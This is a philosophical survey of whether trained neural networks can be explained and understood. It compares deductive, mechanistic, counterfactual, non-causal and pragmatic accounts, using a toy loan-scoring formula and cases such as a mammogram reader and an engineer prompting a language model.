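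The idea that explaining something means describing its mechanism is central to the "new mechanists", a group of philosophers who mostly study biology. To explain how a cell makes a protein, for example, they would describe how RNA binds to a ribosome and moves through it, and every other step until the ribosome releases the finished protein.

Anyone explaining a network by its parts has to choose the size of the parts. They could be transistors, artificial neurons, or larger groups of neurons with a recognisable function, such as the circuits that researchers have found inside some networks. Erasmus and colleagues would normally go no lower than neurons and layers, since there is usually no reason to think that the hardware affects the classification. Páez again objects that the new mechanists had physical parts in mind.

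Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, reports Carl Craver and David Kaplan's view that a mechanistic explanation should include only details relevant to the difference between what happened and some specified alternative. This is less helpful for networks, because almost any weight might make some difference to an output. Buijsman suggests describing the mechanism more coarsely, in terms of the training set, the number of layers and the settings used in training. That makes the list of details manageable, but it mostly explains how the network came to be as it is, and explains much less about how the network gets from an input to an output.

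James Woodward's account is the easiest to apply to the lender. Woodward thinks an explanation must let people say what would have happened if things had been different. At a minimum, it needs the actual value of one variable and a generalisation, at least roughly true, that relates that variable to another. The generalisation must give the outcome that occurred, and it must also correctly give a different outcome for at least one other value of the first variable that someone could set by an intervention.

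With income fixed at 4, the lender's formula relates missed payments to decisions. The applicant has 3 missed payments, and the program refuses the loan. If someone changed the 3 to a 2, the program would approve it, so the missed payments explain the refusal. The day of the week doesn't explain it, because changing the day wouldn't change the decision. The score doesn't explain the applicant's income either, because changing the score wouldn't change what the applicant earns.

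For Woodward, an intervention on a variable must override whatever else would have set it, affect the outcome only through it, and be independent of the outcome's other causes. A clerk who enters 2 missed payments instead of 3 is intervening on missed payments. If a debt adviser gets one missed payment struck from the record and also finds the applicant a better job, that is not an intervention on missed payments, because the applicant's new income might be the reason for the approval.

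Many existing tools show an applicant one altered application that would have succeeded. Buijsman points out that Woodward also requires a generalisation that covers both the actual case and the alternatives.

Erasmus and colleagues leave Woodward's account out of their main argument because he wants explanations to be "deeper or more satisfying", which they regard as a matter of quality. Páez thinks Woodward's account is a more natural choice for networks than any of the accounts they use, since it doesn't depend on physical laws or mechanisms.

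### Explanation without causes

Woodward's account is still about causes, and a trained model may not have any. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, argues that it doesn't. A model is a mathematical function, and the software that computes it is a specification that many different machines can carry out. If a faulty chip makes one of them print the wrong answer, people say that the machine has failed to run the model properly, not that the model has changed. The model is therefore an abstract object rather than the physical process in any particular machine, and abstract objects don't cause anything.

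Buijsman still keeps most of Woodward's account. A model's output depends on its input, and the function depends on the training data and the optimisation procedure. A change to the input meets Woodward's conditions on interventions if one deletes the word "cause" from them, because the change can affect the output only through the function.

The difficulty is that causes explain their effects and not the other way round, but an equation can be read in either direction. Some tools even calculate the smallest change to the input that would produce a desired output. Buijsman recovers the direction from the order of the steps, since any machine that runs the lender's program has to read the income before it can calculate the score. This solution is slightly uncomfortable because it uses causal order in real machines to give direction to an explanation that was supposed to be non-causal.

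In practice the two views nearly always agree, because as long as the computer works, they imply the same output for any given input. They differ if the hardware goes wrong during the calculation. The function then determines only what the output should have been, so an explanation of the actual output has to be causal.

Non-causal explanation is much more convincing for facts that hold for every possible model. Suppose a test estimates each person's probability of carrying a disease, and more women than men are carriers. Buijsman discusses a theorem by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues which implies that, special cases aside, the test must have at least one of three faults:

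- Its estimates are systematically too high or too low for one sex.
- It gives healthy people of one sex higher estimates, on average, than healthy people of the other.
- It gives carriers of one sex higher estimates, on average, than carriers of the other.

A small example shows why. Take 100 women, 20 of them carriers, and 100 men, 10 of them carriers. Suppose the test avoids the last two faults, so that carriers of both sexes get the same average estimate *a* and healthy people of both sexes get the same average *b*. To avoid the first fault as well, the estimates for each sex must add up to its number of carriers:

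20*a* + 80*b* = 20 for the women

10*a* + 90*b* = 10 for the men

The only solution is *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which describes a test that is always certain and always right. Any real test will therefore have one of the three faults, however its makers train it. This completely explains why an engineer can't get rid of all three, and the explanation doesn't include a cause, a mechanism or a law of nature.

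This is called explanation by constraint. The order of the steps can't give it a direction, because the theorem has no steps that a machine carries out. Buijsman accepts that different non-causal explanations may get their direction from different sources.

### Can a network be too complicated to explain?

Erasmus and colleagues defend an "indefeasibility thesis", that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon never makes the phenomenon less explainable. They argue for it on four accounts of explanation: the deductive, the statistical, Salmon's and the new mechanists'. They therefore reject what engineers often assume, that a more accurate network will be harder to explain because it will be more complicated.

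In a deductive explanation, the conclusion still follows if someone replaces one law with ten that together imply it. A lender that used 200 inputs instead of two would need a much longer sum, but the refusal would follow from it just as strictly. Similarly, a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism.

The statistical case is weaker. Additional facts can lower the probability of the explanandum, and Erasmus and colleagues themselves say that the *BRCA1* mutation could not explain a patient's cancer if it made cancer improbable. They reply, in effect, that the type of inference stays the same. That is true, but Hempel wanted the probability to be high as well. (What does the damage here is the content of the new facts, though, and not their number.)

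Researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built a mammogram reader to rate the density of breast tissue, a risk factor for cancer. It has 18 layers and was trained on 41,479 mammograms. Its ratings on a four-category scale matched those of experts 77 per cent of the time in testing and 90 per cent in a clinic.

A deductive explanation of one of the network's ratings would list every weight, how the neurons are connected, the numbers that represent the image, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category. The rating follows from these, as in the toy lender's case, but with a vast number of weights instead of two. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that an explanation of the rating already exists, and that the real problem is that people can't understand it.

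The first of Páez's two main objections is that the list contains no laws. Each entry is a fact about one number in one network, and Hempel explicitly ruled out laws that merely join such facts together. The objection has some force, although the weights together determine a rating for any mammogram, including ones nobody has taken yet.

His second objection is that nobody can check whether the list is true, because many different sets of weights would perform equally well and nobody can tell which set produced the output. This seems to be a mistake, because even if the training data doesn't determine which weights a network ends up with, its engineers can read them once it has been trained.

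In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Yunus Prasetya accepts that complexity does not count against an explanation on any of the four accounts, but argues that it does on a fifth, Philip Kitcher's. According to Kitcher, science explains by deriving as many different phenomena as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. Newton's laws do this well, since the same few principles cover planets, tides and cannonballs. The mammogram reader needs a huge number of premises and covers only mammograms, so it explains poorly by this standard.

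Erasmus and Brunet (2022) reply in *Interpretability and Unification* that an unimpressive explanation is still an explanation. They say that Kitcher's derivations are deductive arguments, and that a derivation from a less unified set of patterns simply advances understanding less. They add that the field as a whole is more unified than any one network, because researchers can use the same methods on many networks.

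The first reply removes one reason for dismissing the argument about Tuesday. Kitcher's followers can say that a better set of patterns would leave the argument out, but anyone who accepts derivations from worse sets needs another reason.

### Turning one explanation into another

If the list of weights is already an explanation, then interpretability research *interprets* explanations rather than finding them, according to Erasmus and colleagues. It starts with an explanation that someone finds hard to understand and produces an easier one that is related to the first in a definite way.

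One such relation is restriction to fewer cases, which they call *local* interpretation. The applicant could be given only the part of the lender's formula that applies to people with her income. With *x* = 4, the condition for approval becomes 8 − 3*m* ≥ 0, so the lender refuses anyone on 40,000 who has missed more than two payments. This rule is accurate for those applicants and easier to use than the whole formula.

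Another is *isomorphism*, where the new explanation has the same structure in a more familiar form. The rule 2*x* ≥ 3*m* is equivalent to *x* ≥ 1.5*m*, which means that the lender approves anyone who earns at least 15,000 for each payment they have missed. Some people who would not have understood the original rule will understand this version at once, which shows that understanding depends on presentation as well as content.

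Researchers can rarely do anything so neat with a large network, and they usually settle for an *approximation*. For example, they may train a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions, to copy the network's outputs. A tree can copy a network as closely as anyone likes, but a close copy of a useful network tends to be so large that it is hard to understand too. Cutting the tree down makes it easier to understand but less accurate. Erasmus and colleagues therefore see a trade-off between accuracy and understanding rather than between accuracy and explanation.

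Interpretations can also change what is being explained. If an explanation says that a variable *v* affects the rating, someone who learns that *v* stands for white areas on the scan can replace *v* with "white areas" throughout. Erasmus and colleagues call this a *total* interpretation, because it changes every part of the explanation. A *partial* interpretation leaves some part unchanged, as when someone finds a shorter proof of the same conclusion from the same premises.

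### Explanations that nobody understands

Pragmatists about explanation, such as Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein, think traditional accounts leave out the audience. Some conclude that a list of weights that no one can understand doesn't explain anything. Räz agrees, and says that the entire history leading up to an output is not an explanation because it is too large for anyone to grasp.

Erasmus and colleagues reply that they can already allow for context by choosing whichever traditional account suits the purpose. They also say that their theory of interpretation needs only the structure that all sides accept, so pragmatists could adopt it with some additions. These replies show that their view is convenient, but give little reason to think the pragmatists are wrong.

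The third reply matters more. On most current accounts, understanding something requires both an explanation and some further condition that depends on the person. These accounts allow that people can explain something without understanding it, and Erasmus and colleagues think that people do this all the time when they are learning.

The logic is correct, but it rules out only one argument for the pragmatist's conclusion. The premise that understanding requires an explanation leaves open whether there are explanations that nobody understands, so a pragmatist can accept it and still insist that an explanation has to be intelligible to someone. The student who recites a proof without following it is a good example for Erasmus and colleagues, but a pragmatist can answer that the proof explains something because other people follow it, whereas nobody follows the list of weights.

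Much of this dispute is about the word "explanation". The European court in the Austrian credit case used it as pragmatists do when it held that an algorithm alone was not enough. Erasmus and colleagues could say instead that the customer had a right to an interpretation, but the company would have had to give him the same thing.

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) wants research to aim directly at making models understandable to the people who deal with them. Unlike van Fraassen, he doesn't adapt the word "explanation" to this aim. In his later chapter, Páez keeps a strict standard for scientific explanation, which includes truth. He argues that networks can't meet this standard and proposes to talk about "understandable AI" instead.

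### When the mechanism itself is the explanation

The *ontic* view is at the opposite extreme from the pragmatists' view. It holds that an explanation is the thing in the world that produces the phenomenon, not a description of it. The explanation of the refusal would be the physical events in the lender's computer, whether or not anyone ever described them. Craver, who defends the view, writes that such explanations "just are" and that there is no question of their being right or wrong.

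The ontic view would immediately make the indefeasibility thesis true, since every existing network would come with its explanation. Erasmus and colleagues do not defend the thesis this way. They agree with Craver that something is an explanation because of how it relates to the world, not because it produces understanding. But people who call for explainable AI already have the network and are asking for something they can read or hear.

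Páez argues that the claim that every network is explainable is either trivial or false. It is trivial if explanations are the causes themselves, and false if they are true descriptions, because nobody can always provide one. Erasmus and colleagues clearly mean descriptions. Whether their claim is then false depends largely on Páez's argument that nobody can know the weights, which fails for any network whose makers still have the weights file. A modest version of the claim is still true, since someone with the file and enough computing time can derive any output the network gives.

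Sheredos, replying to two critics in the debate about the ontic view, suggests that no sense of "explanation" should be ruled out in advance. Once people make clear which sense they mean, they can work out what it takes to explain well in that sense.

### Räz's pluralism

Räz also thinks there are several legitimate notions of both explanation and interpretability, but he warns against inferring one claim from the other. Machine learning is not the same as science, so scientific explanations could be of many kinds even if explanations of machine learning were all of one kind.

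He also denies that fitting a philosophical account is in itself a point in an explanation's favour. Showing that an argument has Hempel's form is "not useful per se", because some arguments of that form, such as the one about Tuesday, are poor explanations. This counts against Erasmus and colleagues even if they are right that the list of weights has the correct form.

The two sets of notions don't correspond one to one. The same output, the refusal, has a deductive explanation, a mechanistic one and one in Woodward's style. A single account of explanation can also cover quite different parts of machine learning. Buijsman uses counterfactual dependence to explain outputs by inputs, and also why some face-recognition systems were much less accurate for people with darker skin. These systems were trained mostly on light-skinned faces, and more representative data greatly reduced the gap. The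 first explanation is about the predictor function, and the second is about how the data shaped it.

Räz hopes that there is a limited set of reasonable requests for explanation, a limited set of acceptable answers to each, and a fairly clear account of why each answer counts as an explanation. He admits that nobody has identified these sets yet.

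## Whether there can be understanding without explanation

People use networks without having Räz's sets, and some become very good at working with networks that nobody has explained. For example, an engineer's company might use a large language model to find payment dates in long contracts. After two years with the same model, she knows that it often picks the wrong date if her instructions come after the contract, and rarely does if they come first. She can usually tell which contracts will cause trouble, and she fixes most of the errors by moving the instructions or splitting the contract in two. But neither she nor anyone else can explain why the order matters.

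If explanation is the only means of understanding, it seems that she doesn't understand the model, however well she predicts and steers it.

### The simple view

Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, defends what he calls the "simple view", that someone understands a phenomenon scientifically if and only if they grasp a correct scientific explanation of it. For Strevens, an explanation is a set of propositions with a certain structure, such as a deductive argument. To grasp it, a person must grasp that the propositions are true and that they fit together in the right way. He thinks this takes more than knowing that the explanation is correct.

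The simple view is about understanding *why*. A person can be fully aware that the cat is on the mat without any idea how it got there. Strevens calls this awareness understanding *that*, and he accepts that someone can have it without an explanation.

On the simple view, the engineer understands more than it first appears. She can say that the model got a particular contract wrong because the instructions came last, and she has moved them often enough to know what happens when they come earlier. By Woodward's standard, that is an explanation. But she can't explain why the order matters at all. So on the simple view she understands individual errors, at least a little, but not the pattern behind them. A counterexample would be someone who understands why something happens but has no explanation of that same thing.

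### Peter Lipton's argument

Peter Lipton tried to provide such counterexamples in *Understanding Without Explanation*, an essay that came out after his death. Khalifa, in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, sets out the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Understanding why something happens is the knowledge that an explanation would give you, rather than the explanation itself.
2. This knowledge is of four kinds: of causes, of necessity, of possibility, and of how different things fit together (unification).
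3. People can get each kind of knowledge without having an explanation.
4. So people can understand why something happens without having an explanation.

Most of the work goes into supporting the third premise.

| Knowledge of | Where it can come from instead | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | A visual model, or practice with a machine | Someone plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, and sees why planets sometimes appear to move backwards |
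| Necessity | An argument that the alternative is impossible | Galileo's argument that heavier bodies don't fall faster |
| Possibility | An explanation that would have been right if things had gone differently | A spectator knows that a boxing match is fixed |
| Unification | An analogy | A scientist sees that a new problem resembles one she has already solved |

In the boxing example, Baker is a much better boxer than Able but has agreed to take a dive in the tenth round. In the fifth, Able knocks Baker out with a lucky punch. Peter Lipton thinks that a spectator who knows only about the fix still has some understanding of why Able won, because she knows that he would have won anyway.

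Strevens replies that the spectator only thinks she understands, because she has the wrong explanation. He seems right that she doesn't understand the result, but she does know something useful. Suppose the lender's program refuses an applicant because of her score, but a later check would have refused her anyway for having no permanent address. If the applicant knows only about the address check, she is wrong about why the program refused her, but she is right that a better payment record wouldn't have been enough.

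Khalifa accepts that all of Peter Lipton's examples involve some understanding, but denies that this makes explanation any less important. For him, explanation is the *ideal* of understanding, meaning that whenever people understand something without an explanation, some correct and reasonably good explanation would give them all of that understanding and more. For example, someone who knows about both the fix and the punch understands Able's win better than the spectator does.

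He adds that the other means can fail completely. For example, the argument "either this law of particle physics holds or unicorns exist; unicorns don't exist; so the law holds" can be sound, but it doesn't show why the law holds.

This gives up the claim that explanation is the only means of understanding. It may also be hard to uphold for large networks. Khalifa uses "reasonably good" to mean that an explanation isn't superhumanly demanding. A complete record of the model's calculations would be too demanding, and nobody knows yet whether there is a shorter explanation of why the order of the instructions matters. If there isn't, the engineer may already have the best understanding available to a human.

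### Does an explanation need words?

Peter Lipton gives an example very similar to the engineer's case. A scientist learns what causes what in a complicated machine by becoming an expert at using it, but she can't put this knowledge into words. Lipton thinks she understands the machine's behaviour but has no explanation of it, because an explanation has to be explicit.

The engineer can state most of what she knows. Her case would be harder if she reworded her requests by feel, nearly always got the right date, and couldn't say what guided her.

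Strevens would say that people can grasp an explanation without being able to put it into words. If an engineer can't state the explanation, someone else may be able to.

Khalifa argues that Peter Lipton's case for understanding without explanation fails whether or not having an explanation requires words. Khalifa imagines Dan, who knows that flipping a switch starts and stops an oscillator but can't put this into words, and Emily, who can do everything Dan can and also describe it. If having an explanation requires words, Emily understands more than Dan because she also knows which sentences describe the causes. If it doesn't, Dan has an explanation too, which he could give by pointing and flipping the switch, much as a person who can't speak could give it in sign language.

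The first half of this is weak. Emily's additional knowledge is a fact about English, which doesn't seem to help her understand why the thing oscillates. The second half is much better. If Dan's knowledge of the causes is the same as Emily's, it's hard to see why only hers should count as an explanation.

So the examples of unspoken knowledge refute the simple view only if explanations must be explicit, and Strevens can reject that requirement. But he can't claim that every skilled user has an unstated explanation. As Khalifa points out, many people know how to ride a bicycle, but few understand the physics that makes it possible. We can't tell from the engineer's success rate alone whether she understands why her rewording works. It may be only a habit that happens to work, which would give her control without understanding. But if she is responding to what actually causes the errors, she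 may have an explanation that she can't state.

### Knowing that it had to be so

Every step of Galileo's argument about falling bodies can be put into words. If heavier bodies fell faster, a light stone tied to a heavy one would slow it down, so the pair would fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair is also a single body heavier than either stone, so it would have to fall faster, which is a contradiction. Peter Lipton concludes that anyone who follows this argument understands why acceleration must be independent of mass, even without learning from it what acceleration does depend on.

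Strevens suspects that Galileo's argument works by drawing on our intuitions about physics, such as the feeling that a bit of rope can't make much difference to how things fall. If these intuitions are part of the correct explanation, people who follow the argument have grasped part of it, but otherwise they only have the impression of understanding. Khalifa thinks Galileo mainly offers criticism. Galileo rules out one possible explanation of how fast things fall, and anyone who knew the right explanation could rule it out too.

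Understanding why something *must* happen is sometimes enough to understand why it *did* happen in a particular case, despite the worry that the two are different. For example, a theorem shows that a test for a disease more common in one sex must, except in special cases, have at least one of three faults. Suppose a statistician spends a month trying to build a test with none of them, fails, and then reads the proof. She now understands why she failed, although she has learned nothing new about what she did that month. Her case wasn't one of the exceptions, so she would have failed however she did the work.

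That supports Peter Lipton's point about necessity, but it isn't clearly a case of understanding without explanation, because Buijsman counts the same theorem as an explanation by constraint. The more kinds of explanation a philosopher accepts, the fewer counterexamples to the simple view remain. Someone who accepts only causal explanations must admit that the statistician understands without an explanation.

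### Understanding a thing and understanding why

Dellsén, in *Beyond Explanation*, concedes that understanding *why* something is the case clearly involves an explanation. His claim is about *objectual* understanding, the understanding of a thing or a system, such as an atom or an economy. He proposes that a person understands a phenomenon if she grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on, what depends on it, and what doesn't. The better the model, the more she understands, and how good it has to be varies with the context.

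Such a model can improve without anyone gaining an explanation. For example, the sun and the moon look almost the same size in the sky by coincidence, though astronomers long suspected a connection. The sun's diameter is about 400 times the moon's, and the sun is about 400 times further away. Dellsén thinks people understand the two apparent sizes better when they learn that one doesn't depend on the other. He likewise interprets Galileo's argument as showing that acceleration doesn't depend on mass.

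He also considers facts that have no explanation. Physicists have measured a constant, roughly 1/137, that describes the strength of electromagnetic forces, and nothing may explain its value. If so, a physicist who discovers this understands electromagnetism better than one who is still looking for the explanation. Strevens partly answers cases like this by saying that physicists understand a fundamental theory in the sense that they can use it to explain other things, even if nobody understands why the theory is true. But that doesn't obviously cover the discovery that no explanation exists.

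Finally, people can understand a thing better by using it to explain something else. Niels Bohr proposed that the electrons in an atom can only have certain orbits, which explained why atoms emit light at certain wavelengths. He didn't explain why the orbits were restricted. Dellsén argues that Bohr still improved people's understanding of the atom, not only of the light it emits.

Dellsén admits that none of these examples is decisive, because a defender of the simple view can always deny that the people in them have gained any understanding. But he thinks having to make such a denial is a real drawback of the view. He reports that Khalifa later defined even minimal understanding as requiring belief in a roughly correct explanation, so that people who follow Galileo's argument gain only what Khalifa calls "proto-understanding".

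The point about independence applies easily to machine learning. An auditor who finds that the lender's program ignores surnames knows more about the program, although the finding doesn't explain any particular refusal.

Dellsén's account also handles the engineer's case most plausibly. She knows that the order of the instructions affects the dates, and presumably that many other things, such as saying "please", do not. Her model of what depends on what is accurate but leaves out everything between the request and the answer, so she understands the language model to some degree. A manager may count that as understanding it, though it may be far too little for a colleague who wants to retrain it. She still doesn't understand why the order matters, and Dellsén doesn't claim that she does.

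### Páez's proposal to aim at understanding directly

Páez doubts that people can usually give a true explanation of an opaque network's decisions, so in his paper on the "pragmatic turn" he looks for other ways to reach understanding. Subway maps, for example, distort the distances between stations but still help passengers understand the subway system. Similar past cases, or a small model that roughly copies a large one, could help people in the same way.

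Páez agrees that the engineer can begin to understand a system by adjusting it and watching what happens, but he doesn't think this is enough. He borrows a distinction from psychology between functional and mechanistic accounts. The functional account of why an alarm clock beeps is that its owner wanted to wake up at seven, and the mechanistic account is that a circuit closed. People with only a functional understanding of a network know what it is for and how its outputs vary with its inputs. But they can't tell whether the patterns they rely on will hold for new data, and if the network does harm, they can't tell a court why. Páez concludes that understanding a decision requires some understanding of how the model works.

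He is right about the risk. If the company starts sending the model scanned contracts, the engineer's rules may stop working without warning. But he goes too far in saying that true counterfactual reasoning is "purely theoretical", based on knowledge of how the model works. An engineer who has moved the instructions in 500 contracts has good evidence about what would happen in the next one if it is similar, but she has no way of telling how far the pattern extends.

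In his later chapter, Páez says that people show they understand a system by using it successfully. They can say what would happen if things were different, and they may be able to fix the system, improve it, profit from it or game it. Others can test these abilities, so nobody has to rely on a person's feeling of having understood. The engineer would do quite well on such a test. But in the same chapter Páez complains that methods that show people how to change an output don't explain *why* it changes, and the engineer doesn't know why either.

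He can reconcile these claims by requiring people to grasp how the parts of a system depend on each other. Successful use is then only evidence of understanding, and that understanding looks very much like Dellsén's model of dependence relations.

Dropping the word "explanation" would change less than it seems to. Páez says it is "largely irrelevant" whether people call his routes to understanding explanations. Researchers would still build small, readable models of large networks. They would judge these models by what people can do with them, which is a good idea whatever the models are called.

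### Is it a mistake to look for rules?

In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2024; in English, 2026), Demichelis argues that the rules people look for inside a network aren't there. He bases this on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's account of how words get their meaning.

Children learn the word "cat" from people who point at cats, use the word and correct mistakes, not from a definition. A rule wouldn't be enough, because the child would need another rule to know how to apply it, and so on without end. Engineers began to train networks on examples because nobody could write down rules for recognising a cat. Demichelis concludes that it makes no sense to ask which rule a trained network follows when it labels a picture "cat". It produces the label because people trained it on examples that they never expressed as rules. He thinks people can interpret such a system, but never fully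 explain it.

Part of the disagreement is about how much an explanation has to achieve. Demichelis expects it to remove all ambiguity, as a mathematical proof does, whereas Woodward, for instance, accepts a generalisation that is roughly true.

The larger problem is that Wittgenstein's regress concerns what makes it *correct* to call something a cat, while people who want to explain a network usually ask what its output depended on. That question can have a definite answer even if nobody can define "cat". One of Demichelis's own examples shows this. A network learned to associate wolves with snow because all the wolves in its training photographs were standing in snow. Anyone who knows this can predict some of the network's mistakes and check those predictions by editing out the snow. In a study of bracketed sums, Hupkes and colleagues went further and found evidence inside a network of which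 of two methods it used.

The argument does fit the engineer rather well. She has learned from cases how the model tends to behave, as people learn a language, and Demichelis thinks we can probably learn more from a system's results than from its mechanisms. But he thinks a liberal society must still try to interpret systems that discriminate against people.

### Doing without understanding

All of these philosophers assume that people want to understand the network. A more radical response is that they often don't need to.

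Nguyen (2026) observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that reliable technology usually comes from theoretical understanding, but that AI researchers often rely on testing and control instead. For example, they can predict a large model's training error from the results of much smaller ones, but they have few good explanations of what the models do. Nguyen also describes how testing can mislead. Some image classifiers are much better at recognising cows on grass than on a beach, and a test in which all the cows are on grass won't reveal this.

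The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people usually want interpretability for some further purpose, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination, and that they can sometimes achieve that purpose without it. For instance, a regulator could compare how often a lender refuses equally creditworthy men and women without knowing how the lender's program works. Her claim differs from Peter Lipton's view that people can understand without an explanation, because she thinks they sometimes don't need to understand the program at all.

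Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, applies a similar thought to trust, asking when people are justified in believing an algorithm's output. Those who favour transparency would justify the belief by tracing how the algorithm arrived at the output. Under Durán's *computational reliabilism*, a person doesn't need to inspect the algorithm and is justified if and only if the output came from a reliable system, meaning one that tends to produce true or scientifically valid outputs across an appropriate range of cases.

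People still need some way to tell which systems are reliable, and Durán suggests three types of indicator:

- *Technical performance*, including accuracy, error handling and the record of similar methods.
- *Scientific practice*, meaning whether experts built the system well and based it on accepted knowledge of the subject.
- *Social scrutiny*, in which other scientists debate the outputs and compare them with what they already know.

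Durán uses a notorious 2016 network to show why accuracy isn't enough. Two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained it on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort people into criminals and non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had apparently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. But the network had no connection to anything researchers know about crime, and Durán concludes that its output didn't justify anyone in believing that a person was a criminal.

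Durán also thinks that transparency would not have helped, because Wu and Zhang couldn't justify an output by citing the same functions that had produced it. This is less convincing, because an explanation of the network might have shown that it relied on something irrelevant, which would have been a good reason to reject it. Durán allows in a footnote that a defender of explainable AI could argue this.

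Durán's positive example is BenevolentAI, a system that searched medical data and research papers and proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists objected that the drug might leave some patients vulnerable to other viruses, and the debate helped establish when the system's suggestion was safe to follow. They could have this debate because they understood much about how the drug acts in the body. Durán's approach therefore still relies on somebody understanding the disease, though not the algorithm.

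On this account, the engineer can be justified in believing the dates her model finds, even though she can't explain how it finds them. But Durán warns that a system may be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology succeeded in the American market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its cancer treatment recommendations matched what local doctors thought best. The engineer's confidence comes from one company's contracts, and she has no theory for judging which other contracts are similar enough for the model to be reliable on them.

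A program's reliability also does little to help a loan applicant if a clerk entered her missed payments incorrectly. The bank may be justified in trusting the program in general, but to find the mistake, she needs to know that missed payments are what counted against her.

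## Whether having an explanation is enough for understanding

If the bank writes to the applicant that missed payments counted against her, she has an explanation of why the program refused her. Having it is enough for her to understand the refusal only if "having" means more than possessing a copy, which is why Strevens's simple view also requires her to *grasp* it.

If "having" an explanation includes grasping it, then the claim that having an explanation is enough for understanding is much more plausible, but also nearly true by definition. How informative the claim is depends on what grasping is and how often people who receive an explanation grasp it.

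### What grasping adds

Grasping an explanation takes more than believing it is correct. An applicant who can't do algebra may take the bank's word that the program refused her because 2*x* − 3*m* was below zero. Her belief is true, but it helps her understand very little.

Philosophers have mostly tried to say what understanding requires beyond having an explanation by listing what a person who grasps the explanation can do. Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* discusses several of these proposals. Stephen Grimm holds that grasping involves seeing how a change in one variable would show up as a change in another. Alison Hills holds that it requires abilities such as following an explanation and constructing one.

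Henk de Regt applies a similar idea to the theory behind an explanation. He says scientists need a theory to be *intelligible* to them, meaning that they have the skills to use it. His test is whether they can recognise what typically follows from the theory without calculating it exactly. Someone who finds the lender's formula intelligible can see that a pay rise helps, that another missed payment hurts, and that a higher income can offset more missed payments. A clerk could calculate every applicant's score for a year without noticing any of this. The formula would be simulatable for him, in Zachary Lipton's sense, but not intelligible.

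Because intelligibility depends on skills, the same explanation can be enough for an accountant and not for her client.

### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld tries to say what underlies these abilities. A fellow graduate student of his once memorised a whole logic proof to write it out quickly in an exam. If the student had forgotten one step in the middle, he could not have continued. An experienced logician, who has probably not memorised the proof, can rebuild it from the rules of the system, the general plan and her knowledge of how such proofs go.

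Under Wilkenfeld's definition of understanding, one person understands a thing better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from an accurate and shorter description. He measures length as statisticians sometimes do, by adding the length of a general hypothesis to the length of whatever the hypothesis leaves out about the data. For example, describing a long sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 takes only the rule and the first digit.

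Suppose two bank employees need to know the lender's decisions for incomes from 10,000 to 100,000, in steps of 10,000, and for zero to nine missed payments. One memorises all 100 decisions. The other remembers that an applicant needs at least 15,000 of income for each missed payment. Both answer every question about those 100 cases correctly. But if someone with an income of 120,000 and seven missed payments applies, only the second can work out that the program will approve the loan, since seven missed payments require an income of 105,000.

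Compressing information is not enough to understand it. A zip file of the lender's records holds the same information in less space, but having it does not help anyone understand the records better. Wilkenfeld considers a similar case, a proof stored as patterns in its strings of symbols, which would suit a computer. He answers that a person must be able to hold the short description in mind and unpack it. Someone who knows only which button starts a program that makes the predictions does not understand much either.

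Wilkenfeld argues that compression matters to understanding, in reply to the possible objection that only usefulness to people does. He says understanding involves applying what one already has to new cases, so it matters how much a person can work out from a small amount of information. This seems right about the two employees. It also explains why a list of weights doesn't give people understanding, since a computer can generate every output from the list but no person can keep the list in her head.

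His account is less clear about what the short description must accurately describe. A rule that reproduces all of a network's outputs is a good compression of what the network does, even if the network computes those outputs in some other way.

### Feeling that one understands

People often judge whether they understand something by a feeling, which is different from having any of these abilities. The philosopher J. D. Trout argued that this sense of understanding is a poor guide, because overconfidence or hindsight can produce it as easily as a correct explanation can.

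This is a problem for studies that ask people how well they understand. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts that explained a model's outputs, with and without a commentary by a large language model. The commentary raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust by 0.26 points, both on five-point scales. The higher ratings may reflect real understanding, but they would look the same if the commentary were merely fluent.

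People tend to overrate their own understanding. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people lowered their estimates of how well they understood everyday devices once they had to explain them. They called this overestimation the *illusion of explanatory depth*. One likely cause is that people who can name the parts of a thing assume they know how the parts work together.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who use explanations of a model. They asked participants to imagine they were private lenders and showed them 16 loan requests, each with a program's prediction of the risk of default. Shading showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the prediction. The researchers watched 40 people use this display and then ran the study online with another 107. Participants thought they understood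 the program less well after the researchers tested them on it.

The shading represented *Shapley values*, which give each input a share of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. For a weighted sum like the toy lender's, the calculation is easy. Suppose the average applicant earns 50,000 and has missed one payment, which gives a score of 10 − 3 = 7. The refused applicant's score was −1, a difference of −8. Her income contributes 2 × (4 − 5) = −2 and her missed payments contribute −3 × (3 − 1) = −6.

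She might wrongly conclude that the program's output depends mainly on missed payments. For someone who earns 10,000 and has missed none, income contributes 2 × (1 − 5) = −8 and missed payments only +3. Both explanations are correct, but neither shows which input matters more in general. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes how users generalize in this way from explanations of single outputs to beliefs about the whole model.

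Making explanations simpler may not improve understanding. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people had a good understanding of the stated content of the explanations they found easiest, but a poor understanding of what those explanations left open.

### What people can do with an explanation

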